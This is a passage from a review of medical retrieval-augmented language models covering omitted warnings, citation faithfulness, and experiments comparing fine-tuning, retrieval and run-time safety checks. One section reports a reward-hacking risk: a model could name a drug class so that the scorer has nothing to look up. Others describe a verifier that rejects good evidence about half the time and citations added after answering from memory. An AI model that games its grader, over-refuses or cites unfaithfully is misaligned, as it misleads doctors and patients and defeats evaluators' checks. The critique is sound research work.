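*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) argues that an answer can mislead a patient even if every sentence is accurate and well cited. The argument draws on linguistic research into how people interpret speech. Listeners expect a helpful speaker to mention whatever matters, so they also draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. Someone who asks for the symptoms of a disease and receives a list will naturally assume that doctors agree the disease exists, because a good doctor would mention any disagreement. A retrieval system tends to answer the literal question, so the patient may come away believing something that the people who wrote the cited pages would deny.

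The researchers tested two search services, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, with 178 queries. Thirty-nine were about 13 diagnoses that much of the medical literature disputes, and the other 139 were about the safety or complications of 28 medical procedures. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels and settled the uncertain ones.

| What the answers mentioned | Google AI Overview | Perplexity |
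|---|---|---|
| That the diagnosis is disputed, when the query was just its name | 100% | 100% |
| That the diagnosis is disputed, when the query asked for its symptoms | 56% | 69% |
| Any statistics on complication rates, when the query asked about complications | 4% | 5% |
| Any benefits of the procedure, when the query asked about complications | 6% | 10% |

They also asked each service why each procedure was safe and why it was dangerous, then compared the web pages cited in the two answers. Jaccard similarity divides the number of pages cited in both answers by the number cited in at least one. It averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, that would be about three shared pages for Google and five for Perplexity. When the two answers shared a page, they used very different parts of it.

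In one example, a user asked whether to get a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer stated, with a citation, that many patients choose one for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from returning. The cited page said that the operation has no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for high-risk patients with certain genetic mutations. The answer's sentence would pass a citation check, but a woman who relied on it might choose a larger operation for a benefit she would not get.

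The disputed diagnoses are the most convincing part of the evidence. Both services mentioned the dispute every time a query contained only the name of the diagnosis, so the information was available to them. For at least some of the symptom queries, the cited pages discussed the controversy but the answer left it out. Better documents would not have fixed those omissions, because the fault lay in how the model used the documents. Training might change that behaviour.

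The rest of the argument has weaker support. A query about danger unsurprisingly leads to different pages from one about safety, and someone who asks only about complications may already know the benefits. Leaving out how rare a complication is seems harder to defend, since it could lead a patient to refuse a useful biopsy. The query analysis measured what the answers contained, but not what patients believed after reading them. It also didn't test either service without retrieval, so it can't show that retrieval caused the omissions, because a model answering from memory might leave out the same things.

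Even so, the doctor who asked what to prescribe for the woman with raised potassium could reasonably take the absence of a warning to mean that none was needed.

### Whether the model used the source

The checks so far compare an answer with its sources, but they don't show where the answer came from. A model might write that trimethoprim raises potassium because it learned this in training, then cite a retrieved drug label that happens to agree. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) call such a citation correct but unfaithful. A citation is faithful only if the model used the document to produce the claim.

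They investigated how one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, decides whether to add a citation. The model answered simple factual questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. The researchers then copied some of the numbers that the model computes internally from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. They measured how strongly the model preferred to open a citation rather than end the sentence, and calculated the effect of each copy:

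score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the strength of that preference in one run. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant document, and 1 after copying numbers from the relevant run into the irrelevant run, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.5, which means the copied numbers restored half of the difference.

The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. For example, a question and a document about Uganda's capital both contain "Uganda". The numbers at the answer itself were not among the most important influences, though we would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a process based on such shortcuts may produce the citation in parallel with the answer.

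Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citation restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers, and weakening others removed nine of 13 unjustified citations. So the process is real and can be adjusted. The adjustment helped much less on questions that required several documents, where the model cited exactly the right set 0.1% of the time before the adjustment and 2.4% after. Some of those failures were only formatting errors, in which the model named a document in words instead of using the expected marker.

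The questions weren't medical, and larger models may work differently. If a clinical model used the same shortcut, it would choose drug citations poorly. The name "trimethoprim" appears in studies of trimethoprim alone, in studies of the combination and in guidelines that advise against both, so a model couldn't distinguish them by matching the name.

An unfaithful citation may be good enough for a doctor checking one claim. If the label contains the warning, she can verify it there, wherever the model learned it. Faithfulness matters more to the hospital. Suppose the hospital replaces an old guideline in the corpus with one that no longer recommends trimethoprim. If the model has been answering from memory and adding citations afterwards, it may keep recommending the drug and cite the new guideline. The hospital can test for this by changing a passage, repeating the question and seeing whether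 the answer changes. A change would show that the passage influences the answer in that case, but not that every citation is faithful.

### How often researchers test citations

Most studies of medical retrieval do not report checking whether the evidence supports the answer. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 157 studies of retrieval-augmented systems in health care, published or posted between January 2024 and May 2026.

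| What the study reported | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check that evidence supported the answer | 116 | 73.9% |
| A check of individual claims, sentences or sources | 22 | 14.0% |
| A check that cited sources were real, accurate and supportive | 12 | 7.6% |
| A test of how the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 | 5.7% |
| Any formal evaluation of safety | 45 | 28.7% |

Some of the systems may not have shown citations, in which case their developers had none to test. But Zhao and colleagues included terms such as "hallucination" and "citation and source correctness" in their search, which should have favoured studies that ran these checks. So the share of all medical retrieval studies that test citations could be even lower than 7.6%.

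Nine studies of conflicting evidence are too few, because guidelines often disagree, as American and European ones do about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. A system that retrieves only one guideline can give an answer that is fully supported but doesn't mention the disagreement.

The review's definition of citation correctness also does not require researchers to compare the source with the patient's record or to look for missing warnings. The review could therefore count a study among the 12 that tested citations even if its researchers gave full marks to the reply about the woman with raised potassium.

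## Experiments that compare training with retrieval

Most experiments so far have tested either training or retrieval, but not both, so they cannot show what one method would add to the other.

### Four versions of one model

The simplest such experiment compares four versions of the same model on the same questions. One version has neither method, one has training only, one has retrieval only, and one has both. If N, T, R and B are the percentages of safe answers from these versions, in that order, the interaction is

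I = B − T − R + N

The formula is easier to understand as (B − R) − (T − N). The first bracket is the gain from training a model that has retrieval, and the second is the gain from training a model without it. An interaction of zero means training helps equally in both cases. If the interaction is negative, training helps less when the model has retrieval, and retrieval likewise helps less after training.

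Suppose again that a model gives 20 unsafe answers out of 100 with neither method, and 10 with either one alone. The table shows four possible results with both methods.

| Unsafe answers with both methods | What it would mean | Interaction, percentage points | Interaction, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Each method disrupts the other | −13 | −1.11 |
| 10 | The second method adds nothing | −10 | −0.81 |
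| 5 | The second method halves the remaining errors | −5 | −0.06 |
| 4 | The second method does slightly better than that | −4 | +0.17 |

The interaction in percentage points is negative in every row, even where the second method clearly helps. After the first method reduces unsafe answers by 10 points, only 10 unsafe answers remain, so the second method would have to remove all of them to match that gain. A negative interaction therefore doesn't prove that two methods are substitutes.

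Log-odds reduce this problem. The log-odds of a safe answer are the natural logarithm of the ratio of safe to unsafe answers. Halving the errors from 20 to 10 per 100 answers raises the log-odds by 0.81, and halving them again raises the log-odds by a similar 0.75. On this scale, the interaction is close to zero when each method removes the same fraction of errors whether or not the other is present.

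A hospital also needs to compare the version that uses both methods with the better of the two single-method versions. If the methods are substitutes, the combination should be no better. A small test can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find a statistically significant gain is weak evidence that the methods are substitutes.

### The Mayo Clinic's postoperative questions

In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) at the Mayo Clinic compared four versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions that patients might ask after an operation. They fine-tuned one version on 450 questions with expert-written answers about matters such as pain, drains and wound care. For the retrieval version, they searched about 360 pages of patient-education material and put the 20 best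 passages in the prompt. A third version combined the fine-tuned model with the same search.

The test had 150 invented questions. One hundred were routine, 20 described emergencies, and 30 were unrelated to postoperative care, so the model was supposed to decline those. Three clinicians marked each answer right or wrong without knowing which version had written it, and the majority decided.

| Questions | Neither | Training only | Retrieval only | Both | Interaction |
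|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 102 (68.0%) | 139 (92.7%) | 137 (91.3%) | 146 (97.3%) | −28 answers (−18.7 points) |
| 120 in scope | 102 (85.0%) | 109 (90.8%) | 110 (91.7%) | 116 (96.7%) | −1 answer (−0.8 points) |
| 30 out of scope | 0 (0%) | 30 (100%) | 27 (90%) | 30 (100%) | −27 answers (−90 points) |

The first row looks like strong evidence that training and retrieval substitute for each other. Training added 24.7 percentage points to the plain model but only 6.0 to the model with retrieval. Retrieval added 23.3 points to the plain model and 4.7 to the trained model. The interaction is −0.54 in log-odds.

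Much of this is a ceiling effect. If the two gains had added up, the version with both would have scored 116%. Even a perfect score would have produced an interaction of −16.0 points, so most of the −18.7 was inevitable once each single-method version had scored over 90%. The log-odds have no such ceiling, but here they depend heavily on the four errors that the version with both made. A rough 95% confidence interval, which treats the four sets of answers as independent, runs from −1.9 to 0.8 and so includes zero.

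The comparison also has a more basic flaw. The three improved versions received instructions on when to refuse a question and when to send a patient for urgent care, with set wording to use. The plain model received only the question. It answered all 30 out-of-scope questions, as one would expect from a general assistant that had not been told to discuss only surgery. The experiment therefore changed the instructions as well as the training and retrieval, and the plain model had none of these additions.

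These 30 questions account for 27 of the 28 answers behind the interaction. If the plain model had received the instructions and declined 27 of the 30 questions, the interaction on them would have been zero. If it had declined all 30, the interaction would have been positive. Prabha and colleagues attribute the refusal scores mainly to compliance with the instructions.

The 50 emergency and out-of-scope questions also appeared word for word in the validation set, which the researchers used to choose the trained model and the search settings. The questions were not in the training set, so the model had not learned their answers directly. But a good score on questions used to select the system is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones.

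### Which errors each method removed

On the 120 in-scope questions, there is almost no evidence that the two methods substitute for each other. The interaction amounts to one answer, and in log-odds it is positive (0.41). The rough 95% interval is wide, from −1.0 to 1.8, so the methods could overlap considerably or reinforce each other. Only the version with both methods was significantly more accurate than the plain model (p = 0.02). These 120 questions still include the 20 emergencies, for which the improved versions had both the extra instructions and the advantage of the validation set.

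The paper's odds ratios can be used to calculate how many errors each version corrected and introduced. When two versions answer the same questions, the odds ratio is the number that only the second version got right, divided by the number that only the first got right. The version with both methods got seven more questions right than the version with training alone, and the odds ratio is 3.3. The only whole numbers that fit are ten errors corrected and three introduced. The same calculation for the other versions gives this breakdown.

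| Version | The plain model's errors that remained | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18 | – | 18 |
| Training only | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Retrieval only | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Training and retrieval each corrected 16 of the plain model's 18 errors, so at least 14 errors must have been corrected by both. The two methods were therefore close to substitutes for correcting the original errors.

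But each method also caused errors that the plain model had not made, and the two methods' new errors were mostly different. The training-only and retrieval-only models had only three errors in common. Adding training to the retrieval-only model corrected six of its ten errors and introduced none, while adding retrieval to the training-only model corrected ten of its eleven errors and introduced three. The combined model did better mainly because each method prevented many of the errors the other introduced.

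This pattern involves very few questions, and neither gain over a single method was statistically significant. The new errors may also be due to shorter answers, which are more likely to omit something that a marker expects. The plain model's answers averaged 562 words, while the others averaged between 105 and 145. This difference could also have helped the clinicians guess which answers came from the plain model. On the 93 questions where all three clinicians agreed about every version, the three improved versions did about equally well.

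The training answers, the retrieval corpus and the reference answers used for marking all came from the same patient-education material, so the two methods gave the model much of the same information. Retrieval should matter more when guidance has changed since training or when a hospital has its own protocol, but this test covered neither case.

The study also used medical fine-tuning rather than safety training. The model learned from good answers about recovery after surgery, but it was not trained to prefer safe answers over dangerous ones. The study is therefore better evidence about how fine-tuning and retrieval compare as ways to supply postoperative knowledge than about whether retrieval can replace safety training.

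### Preferences scored by a knowledge graph

Abdullah and colleagues compared retrieval with training aimed at safety. They trained a neural network on a knowledge graph to score how physiologically safe an answer is. The graph has 847,392 entries and about 3.2 million relations, drawn from sources that include the drug database DrugBank. Language models learn preferences from the network's scores, so doctors don't have to compare pairs of answers.

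In each round of training, the language model writes eight answers to every question. A program finds the drugs, diseases and other medical terms in each answer and looks them up in the graph. The neural network then computes a score between 0 and 1:

s = S_hom × σ(S_path) × (1 − P_int)

S_hom is high if the answer is consistent with keeping quantities such as potassium within safe limits. S_path measures how plausibly chains of up to three relations in the graph connect the things the answer mentions, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. P_int is the severity of the worst drug interaction, from 0 for none to 1 for the most severe.

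In an example with invented numbers, one answer recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole together with an ACE inhibitor and has S_hom = 0.5, σ(S_path) = 0.9 and P_int = 0.8. Its score is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. A safer answer with values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.73. If the program averaged the three factors instead, the scores would be 0.53 and 0.90, and the dangerous interaction would count for much less. When Abdullah and colleagues tried averaging, the final model's safety score fell from 90.8% to 86.2%.

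The program keeps one better and one worse answer to each question as a preference pair. It trains the model on these pairs with ORPO, which combines supervised and preference training. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round. Training takes five rounds because the first round's pairs mostly contain mistakes that the model soon stops making. Over the rounds, the average score difference within a pair fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as the remaining mistakes became subtler. After training, the model works without the graph.

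The scoring procedure appears to miss interactions with drugs that the answer doesn't name. According to the algorithm in the paper, the program extracts drugs from the answer, not from the question. The reply to the woman with the bladder infection named only the antibiotic, so if the program works exactly as the paper describes, it could not penalise the interaction with her ACE inhibitor. An answer that named both drugs and warned about the interaction might even score worse than one that ignored it.

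### Retrieval beat one kind of preference training and lost to another

Abdullah and colleagues tested the methods on their own Clinical Safety Benchmark. Experts wrote its 2,500 scenarios from textbook patterns, covering drug interactions, contraindications, dosing errors and similar dangers. The researchers set aside 500 of these for testing. The clinical safety score is the share of answers that the graph-based scorer rates above 0.85. A second score is the share of answers that trigger no alert from a separate program with fixed rules about contraindications and physiological limits. All the versions in the table use Mistral 7B, a small open model.

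| Method | Clinical safety score | Rule-engine score | Errors found by physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical fine-tuning only | 58.4% | 54.6% | 23.7% |
| With simple retrieval | 63.2% | 60.8% | not rated |
| ORPO with 5,000 human preferences | 69.5% | 65.2% | 14.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the benchmark's training scenarios | 71.8% | 67.3% | 11.4% |
| Graph-based ORPO, first round | 78.2% | 74.8% | not rated |
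| With dense retrieval and reranking | 78.3% | 74.2% | not rated |
| With rule-based self-correction | 79.4% | 83.7% | not rated |
| Graph-based ORPO, fifth round | 90.8% | 86.4% | 5.1% |

Dense retrieval, which uses embeddings to find passages, scored about 9 points higher than ordinary preference training and about 12 points lower than the full graph-based method on both automatic scores. Simple retrieval did worse than either kind of preference training. The quality of each method mattered at least as much as the choice between training and retrieval, since better retrieval raised simple retrieval's safety score by 15 points and better preferences raised ordinary ORPO's by 21.

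The paper emphasises a gain of 27.6 points over simple, standard retrieval. The 12.5-point gain over dense retrieval is a fairer measure of what a hospital with a good search system might get from this training.

Preference training beat retrieval in this experiment only when the preferences came from a fairly sophisticated scorer. When the researchers replaced the graph-based scorer with a simpler rule-based one during training, the clinical safety score fell to 77.4%, slightly below dense retrieval. With a simpler graph-based scorer, it was 81.6%.

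When the researchers made the scenarios messier by removing details, using ambiguous abbreviations and rearranging the text, dense retrieval lost 9.4 points, ordinary ORPO lost 6.9 and the full method lost 6.6. Dense retrieval still beat ordinary ORPO, but its lead narrowed to about 6 points. Missing drug names and unclear abbreviations hurt retrieval most, probably because a search depends on the words in the question.

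### How far to trust the graph-based results

The most obvious concern is reward hacking, because the same neural network chose the training pairs and graded the test. For example, a model could name a drug class instead of a specific drug, so that the program has nothing to look up. Abdullah and colleagues acknowledge this danger and offer the rule-engine score as an independent check.

The check against the rule engine is reassuring but not fully independent. The rule engine shares no trained components with the graph-based scorer, and the full method scored best on both. The paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between the two scores across methods, although its published figures give about 0.94. But the knowledge graph includes DrugBank, and the paper calls the rule engine DrugBank-Rule. If both programs take their drug interactions from DrugBank, both will miss any interaction it lacks.

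The rule-engine score also favours the self-correction method, in which the engine inspects each answer and the model rewrites any that trigger an alert, up to three times. The method therefore corrects its answers against the test's own rules before the test. The graph-based method beat self-correction by 11.4 points on the clinical safety score but by only 2.7 on the rule-engine score. Each score probably favours the method that used the same program, so the real difference may lie between these two margins.

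The graph-based method may also have had more relevant training data than its competitors. It used 1,750 training questions, probably the benchmark's own training set, which is exactly that size. The test scenarios were different, and the researchers limited their overlap with the training material, but both sets had the same purpose and covered the same types of danger. The ordinary ORPO model was trained on 5,000 human preferences instead.

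One comparison measures part of this advantage. Fine-tuning on the 1,750 training scenarios raised the clinical safety score from 58.4% to 71.8%, about two-fifths of the full method's gain over medical fine-tuning. Training on similar scenarios therefore doesn't explain the whole result. A stricter comparison would train a model with ordinary ORPO on the same scenarios, with doctors choosing the better answers.

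Physicians' judgments would avoid the problem of shared scorers, but there are too few of them to settle much. Five physicians checked 100 answers from each of six methods for physiologically impossible statements. They found such statements in 5.1% of the full method's answers, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 11.3%. The rate for ordinary ORPO was 14.1%, which gives an interval of about 9% to 22% for the same number of answers. The full method is probably better than ordinary ORPO, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The rate was 9.8% for a model that used the rule engine as a check, and 100 answers per method are too few to distinguish that reliably from 5.1%.

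According to the paper, physicians rated only six methods. None of the six used retrieval, so only the automatic scores support the claim that graph-based training is safer than retrieval. The paper's tables of variants also list physician error rates for many other versions. It is unclear where those figures came from, so they deserve little weight.

All the scenarios are invented, too. Real medical records are longer and messier, and Abdullah and colleagues say their results do not show that the method is ready for use with patients.

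### The missing version with both methods

The experiment includes three of the four versions needed to test whether one safety method can substitute for the other. Medical fine-tuning alone, which can serve as the version with neither method, scored 58.4%. Graph-based training scored 90.8%, and dense retrieval scored 78.3%. Nobody tested the fourth version, the graph-trained model with retrieval, although the model's developers propose adding a program that checks its answers at run time.

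If retrieval added nothing to the graph-trained model, the fourth version would also score about 90.8%, or 46 unsafe answers out of 500. If the two methods' gains added up in log-odds, it would score about 96.2%, or 19 unsafe answers. A score near 90.8% would support substitution, while a score near 96.2% would mean that retrieval still removes many of the remaining errors. A score below 90.8% would suggest that the retrieved text interferes with the training.

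Retrieval might help because a search of current documents could supply facts that the knowledge graph lacked. Gaps in the graph were the largest cause of the trained model's remaining failures, and about two-thirds of these involved cancer treatment, where drugs and evidence change quickly. Updating the model through training is slower because the researchers would have to retrain both the scorer and the language model whenever the graph changed. A full run took 42.6 hours of GPU time, not counting the work of updating and checking the graph.

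But long passages could also distract a model with only 7 billion parameters. The fourth version would have taken little extra work to test, since the trained model and the search system already existed.

### Medical models with two kinds of retrieval

A radiology experiment allows a rough four-version comparison for medical fine-tuning. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on 104 multiple-choice questions that described patients and scans in text only. Each model answered with the question alone, with ordinary retrieval from the radiology reference site Radiopaedia, and with a multi-step search of the same site. This study is separate from the later radiology test with high-risk labels.

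In the multi-step search, one language model extracts the main clinical concepts from the question. The system then investigates each possible answer separately, repeating searches when necessary. A second language model writes a report on the evidence for and against each answer, and the model under test reads this report before choosing an answer.

Four of the models had medical fine-tuning. Their average accuracy rose from 67% to 75% with multi-step search (p = 0.001) but stayed at 67% with ordinary retrieval. None of the four models individually improved significantly. On a second set of 65 exam questions, their average gain was not significant (p = 0.238), although a real gain of a few points could easily go undetected with so few questions.

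Two of the medical models, Google's MedGemma 4B and 27B, have general counterparts of the same size in the study. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 104.

| Model | Question alone | Ordinary retrieval | Multi-step search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (general) | 48 | 55 | 64 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 58 | 54 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B (general) | 68 | 69 | 79 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 74 | 78 | 84 |

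With multi-step search, the interaction is −4.8 percentage points for the small pair (69 − 58 − 64 + 48 = −5 answers) and −1.0 point for the large pair. At both sizes, the medical model with this search got five more questions right than the general model with the same search, and at least ten more than the medical model alone. In these results, the gains from medical fine-tuning and multi-step search mostly add together, with a modest overlap. Differences of a few questions could easily be due to chance.

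The results for ordinary retrieval are less consistent. The interaction is −10.6 points for the small pair and +2.9 points for the large one. The small medical model with ordinary retrieval did worse than either the medical model alone or the general model with retrieval. Perhaps the small model could not handle loosely relevant passages, while a prepared report made the evidence easier to use.

The multi-step gain comes partly from other language models, which chose the search terms and organised the evidence. A weak model given a stronger model's analysis benefits from some of that model's reasoning as well as from the documents. Multi-step search was also slower. Across the models that the researchers timed, an answer took an average of 324 seconds with it and 54 seconds without it. The longer wait might be acceptable for a difficult scan report, but not for a doctor who wants to prescribe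 an antibiotic during an appointment.

The search found fully relevant material for only 48 of the 104 questions, under a strict standard that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. Average accuracy across all 25 models rose from 68% to 81% on those 48 questions, and from 67% to 75% on the full set. Better search might therefore have increased the gains.

The largest models, such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, did not improve significantly as a group with either kind of retrieval. Several of the large models already scored above 80% without retrieval, so a ceiling effect could again make it look redundant. The researchers ran the tests in July and August 2025, and newer models may need help with even fewer of these questions.

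Wind and colleagues measured accuracy but not danger, and the two diverged under multi-step search in the later radiology test. The MedGemma comparison therefore can't show whether a model with safety training still needs retrieval to avoid harming patients, though it suggests that learned medical knowledge and retrieved evidence can both be useful.

### Why comparisons of products cannot isolate a method

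A hospital usually chooses between finished products, so it may look for a test that compares them directly. For example, a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* compared general language models with clinical search products. Such tests can help a hospital choose a product for the tasks they cover, but they can't show whether training or retrieval made that product safer.

A clinical search product and a general model may differ in their underlying model, training, instructions, documents, search program and any checks on the finished answer. The general model may also search the web. If the clinical product does worse, its retrieval may be harmful, or its underlying model may be weaker and would do even worse without retrieval. If it does better, the cause may be a well-chosen corpus or careful instructions about when to warn a doctor.

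The four-version test avoids this by changing one thing at a time. Outsiders usually can't run it on a commercial product because they can't remove the product's safety training or replace its search. The developer could test the four versions and publish the results, ideally giving all four the same safety instructions.

### What 35 studies say about different tasks

Few experiments combine the methods cleanly, so reviewers have looked for patterns across many separate studies. Patel and colleagues divided the 35 studies they reviewed into seven that mainly used fine-tuning, 17 that used retrieval and 11 they called hybrid. They found the best method depended on the task.

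Fine-tuning worked best for narrow tasks with clear answers and labelled examples. One fine-tuned model detected cancer from patterns in DNA fragments in the blood, with an area under the curve of 0.912 on outside data. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means the model perfectly separates patients with and without cancer. Another fine-tuned model found newly identified strokes in Japanese radiology reports. Retrieval would probably have added little to either task, because the models had to learn a pattern rather than look up a recommendation.

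Retrieval worked best when a trusted document contained the answer. When researchers gave models the 2020 European guideline on acute coronary syndromes, which include heart attacks, ChatGPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 92.1% and DeepSeek R1's from 78.9% to 94.7%. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 38 questions, in which case DeepSeek R1 gave six more correct answers with the guideline.

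Patel and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, gained little or nothing from retrieval. They cite one study in radiation oncology. The radiology experiment found something similar for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored 82% alone, 79% with ordinary retrieval and 80% with multi-step search. On the heart guideline, however, retrieval raised DeepSeek-R1's score by about 16 points. Reasoning may help a model work out a likely diagnosis from what it already knows, but the model can't work out by reasoning alone what a particular committee recommended in 2020.

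The hybrid systems had the highest scores on complex tasks, but this doesn't show that training and retrieval complement each other, because the review's hybrid group also includes other combinations. The review describes one system for diagnosing strokes that combined fine-tuning with software tools and structured notes, and one for liver cancer that combined retrieval with image analysis and a detailed prompt. Neither description includes both training of the language model and document retrieval. Hybrid systems also had different tasks and scoring methods from the others, so a higher average score for the group doesn't measure what either method added.

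The reviewers did not calculate an average effect, because the studies differed too much in their models, tasks and measures. Their conclusions about tasks are a reasonable starting point for choosing what to test, but they do not estimate how much safer a hospital's system would become.

Of the 35 studies, 25 had a high risk of bias, mainly because they did too little testing on data from outside the original setting, did not check whether models' stated confidence matched their accuracy, or reported their methods incompletely. The stroke system shows why outside data matter. It distinguished strokes from other conditions in 99.0% of cases from its original setting, 95.5% at one outside site and 79.1% at another. The drop of about 20 points between the original setting and the second outside site is much larger than the differences between training, retrieval and their combination on the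 Mayo Clinic's in-scope questions.

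## Combining training, retrieval and automatic checks

The Mayo Clinic's most accurate system simply added document search to a fine-tuned model. Developers can also train the search program, train the model to treat good and bad passages differently, or have another program check each answer before anyone reads it. A hospital that combines these safeguards can't assume each one will catch errors the others miss.

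### Training the search on hospital records

The doctor treating the woman with the bladder infection needs her potassium result, which may be in an old discharge letter full of local abbreviations. General embedding models are trained on few such documents. *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding model trained on 400,000 documents from University Hospital Essen in Germany, including discharge letters and radiology reports.

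They split the documents into about 3.2 million short passages, and a language model wrote five questions about each. After simple filtering, 11 million questions remained, each paired with its passage. Training moves a question's embedding towards its own passage and away from the other passages in the same batch of 1,024. For a question *q* from passage *d*, the standard form of this loss is

L = −log [ exp(s cos(q, d)) / Σⱼ exp(s cos(q, dⱼ)) ]

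The sum runs over every passage in the batch, including *d*, and *s* is a fixed positive number. Training on a question about "high potassium" written from a passage on "hyperkalaemia" would bring the two terms closer together.

On documents from patients outside the training data, mean average precision rose from 0.14 to 0.27. This measure is higher when a search ranks relevant passages earlier. If a question has two relevant passages and the search ranks them second and fifth, its average precision is (1/2 + 2/5)/2, or 0.45. The researchers counted a passage as relevant only if the language model had written the same question about it, so a passage could contain the answer and still count as a mistake. For this reason, the improvement is more informative than the low scores.

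The effect on answers was much smaller.

| What the system searched | Support for the reference answer in the passages found: original / trained | Similarity of the answer to the reference: original / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Documents from all patients | 0.774 / 0.860 | 0.756 / 0.769 |
| Documents from one patient | 0.927 / 0.938 | 0.778 / 0.781 |

Doctors usually ask about one patient, and the training barely changed the answers to those questions. But the test made searching a single patient's records very easy. Each of its 487 documents apparently came from a different patient, so each patient had about four passages, and the search could return three of them. Training might help more with a record that runs to hundreds of pages. The similarity score is also a poor measure of safety, since an answer with the wrong potassium value can closely resemble the right one.

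A physician who checked 200 of the training pairs found that 18% of the questions had no answer in their passage and another 6% of the pairs contained errors. The search improved anyway, perhaps because even a flawed question shares vocabulary with its passage. But the same language model wrote the training and test questions, so the embedding model may partly have learned how that model phrases questions. Physicians and students removed poor test questions but did not write new ones. Arzideh and colleagues also warn that their model may have learned the hospital's document templates, which another hospital would not share.

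### Training a model to use evidence or admit that it is missing

Better search cannot find an answer that the corpus lacks, and it may return documents that contradict each other. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), contradictory documents reduced the word overlap between models' answers and the reference answers by 18.2% on average. The answers kept their meaning better than their wording, so accuracy probably fell by less. A medically fine-tuned model did not consistently do better than general models.

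Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, used DPO on about 17,000 examples to train models to handle mixed evidence. Each example had a question and five documents, only some of which supported the answer. The preferred response either reasoned from the documents with citations or stated that the evidence was insufficient. The rejected responses showed four faults: reasoning without support, leaving out information needed for the answer, refusing despite good evidence, and citing similar documents that did not support the claim.

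The trained model acts as a verifier. If it finds the evidence insufficient, it describes what is missing and the system searches again, up to three times. Ning and colleagues tested the training and the repeated search separately and together, which allows another comparison of four versions, all with some retrieval. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Single search, no training | Single search, training | Repeated search, no training | Repeated search, training |
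|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.7% | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.7% |

The interaction is +1.2 percentage points for Llama and +0.1 for Qwen, so the training helped at least as much with the better search as with the weaker one. These gains in exam accuracy are modest, but they don't suggest that training to use evidence and better retrieval substitute for each other.

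Training also reduced the faults it targeted. Unsupported reasoning fell from 57.9% to 43.0% on one set of questions, and refusal despite sufficient evidence fell from 63.3% to 49.1% on another. The verifier still rejected good evidence about half the time, which is far too cautious. The researchers used the same program to judge whether documents supported a claim when they built the training data and when they counted the faults, so some of the improvement may be specific to that program.

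If the third search also fails, the system answers from what the model learned in training. This makes sense in an exam, where only an answer can earn marks. In a clinic, it would hide the verifier's most useful result, that the search found no adequate evidence, unless the system also showed this to the doctor.

The choice of examples largely determines whether a model learns to abstain. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward for staying faithful to retrieved evidence. The model first learns from 38,000 worked examples that all end in a correct answer, so they can teach it how to use evidence but not when to abstain. The program that scores faithfulness also reads only the first 512 tokens of the evidence, so it could miss a warning that appears later.

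*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), which is not about medicine, trains the model to judge each document before answering, and 31% of its 943 examples include refusals. Outdated information, such as a superseded guideline, is covered by 136 examples, but misinformation by only 20. A hospital worried about false documents would need many more examples with misinformation.

Developers can also make a system abstain without retraining its model. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open models correct documents, incorrect documents or both. They then ranked the answers by a score that combined the model's confidence with a detector of conflicting evidence, and withheld the lowest-ranked ones. When all the documents were incorrect, the remaining answers were on average 7.2 to 33.4 percentage points more accurate than those kept by ranking on confidence alone.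 When an incorrect document came before a correct one, the gain was 3.6 to 14.4 points. To get these gains, the system left a quarter to three-quarters of the questions unanswered, and someone else would have to deal with those.

### CareGuardAI

A run-time check inspects the answer without changing the model or the corpus. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for patients' questions. A small controller model first classifies the question and looks for signs of vulnerability, such as pregnancy. It can ask the patient multiple-choice questions about symptoms or medical history. Fixed rules turn the results into instructions, such as not to prescribe, and GPT-4o-mini then writes an answer.

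Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rate the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical danger and the other for hallucination. The system releases the answer only if both ratings are 2 or lower. Otherwise it sends the answer back with comments, up to three times. If the answer still fails, the system blocks it and advises the patient to see a professional.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini alone: answers within both limits | CareGuardAI: answers within both limits | CareGuardAI: answers blocked |
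|---|---|---|---|
| 466 questions from the patient's perspective | 84.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| 450 harmful requests from MedSafetyBench | 86.7% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
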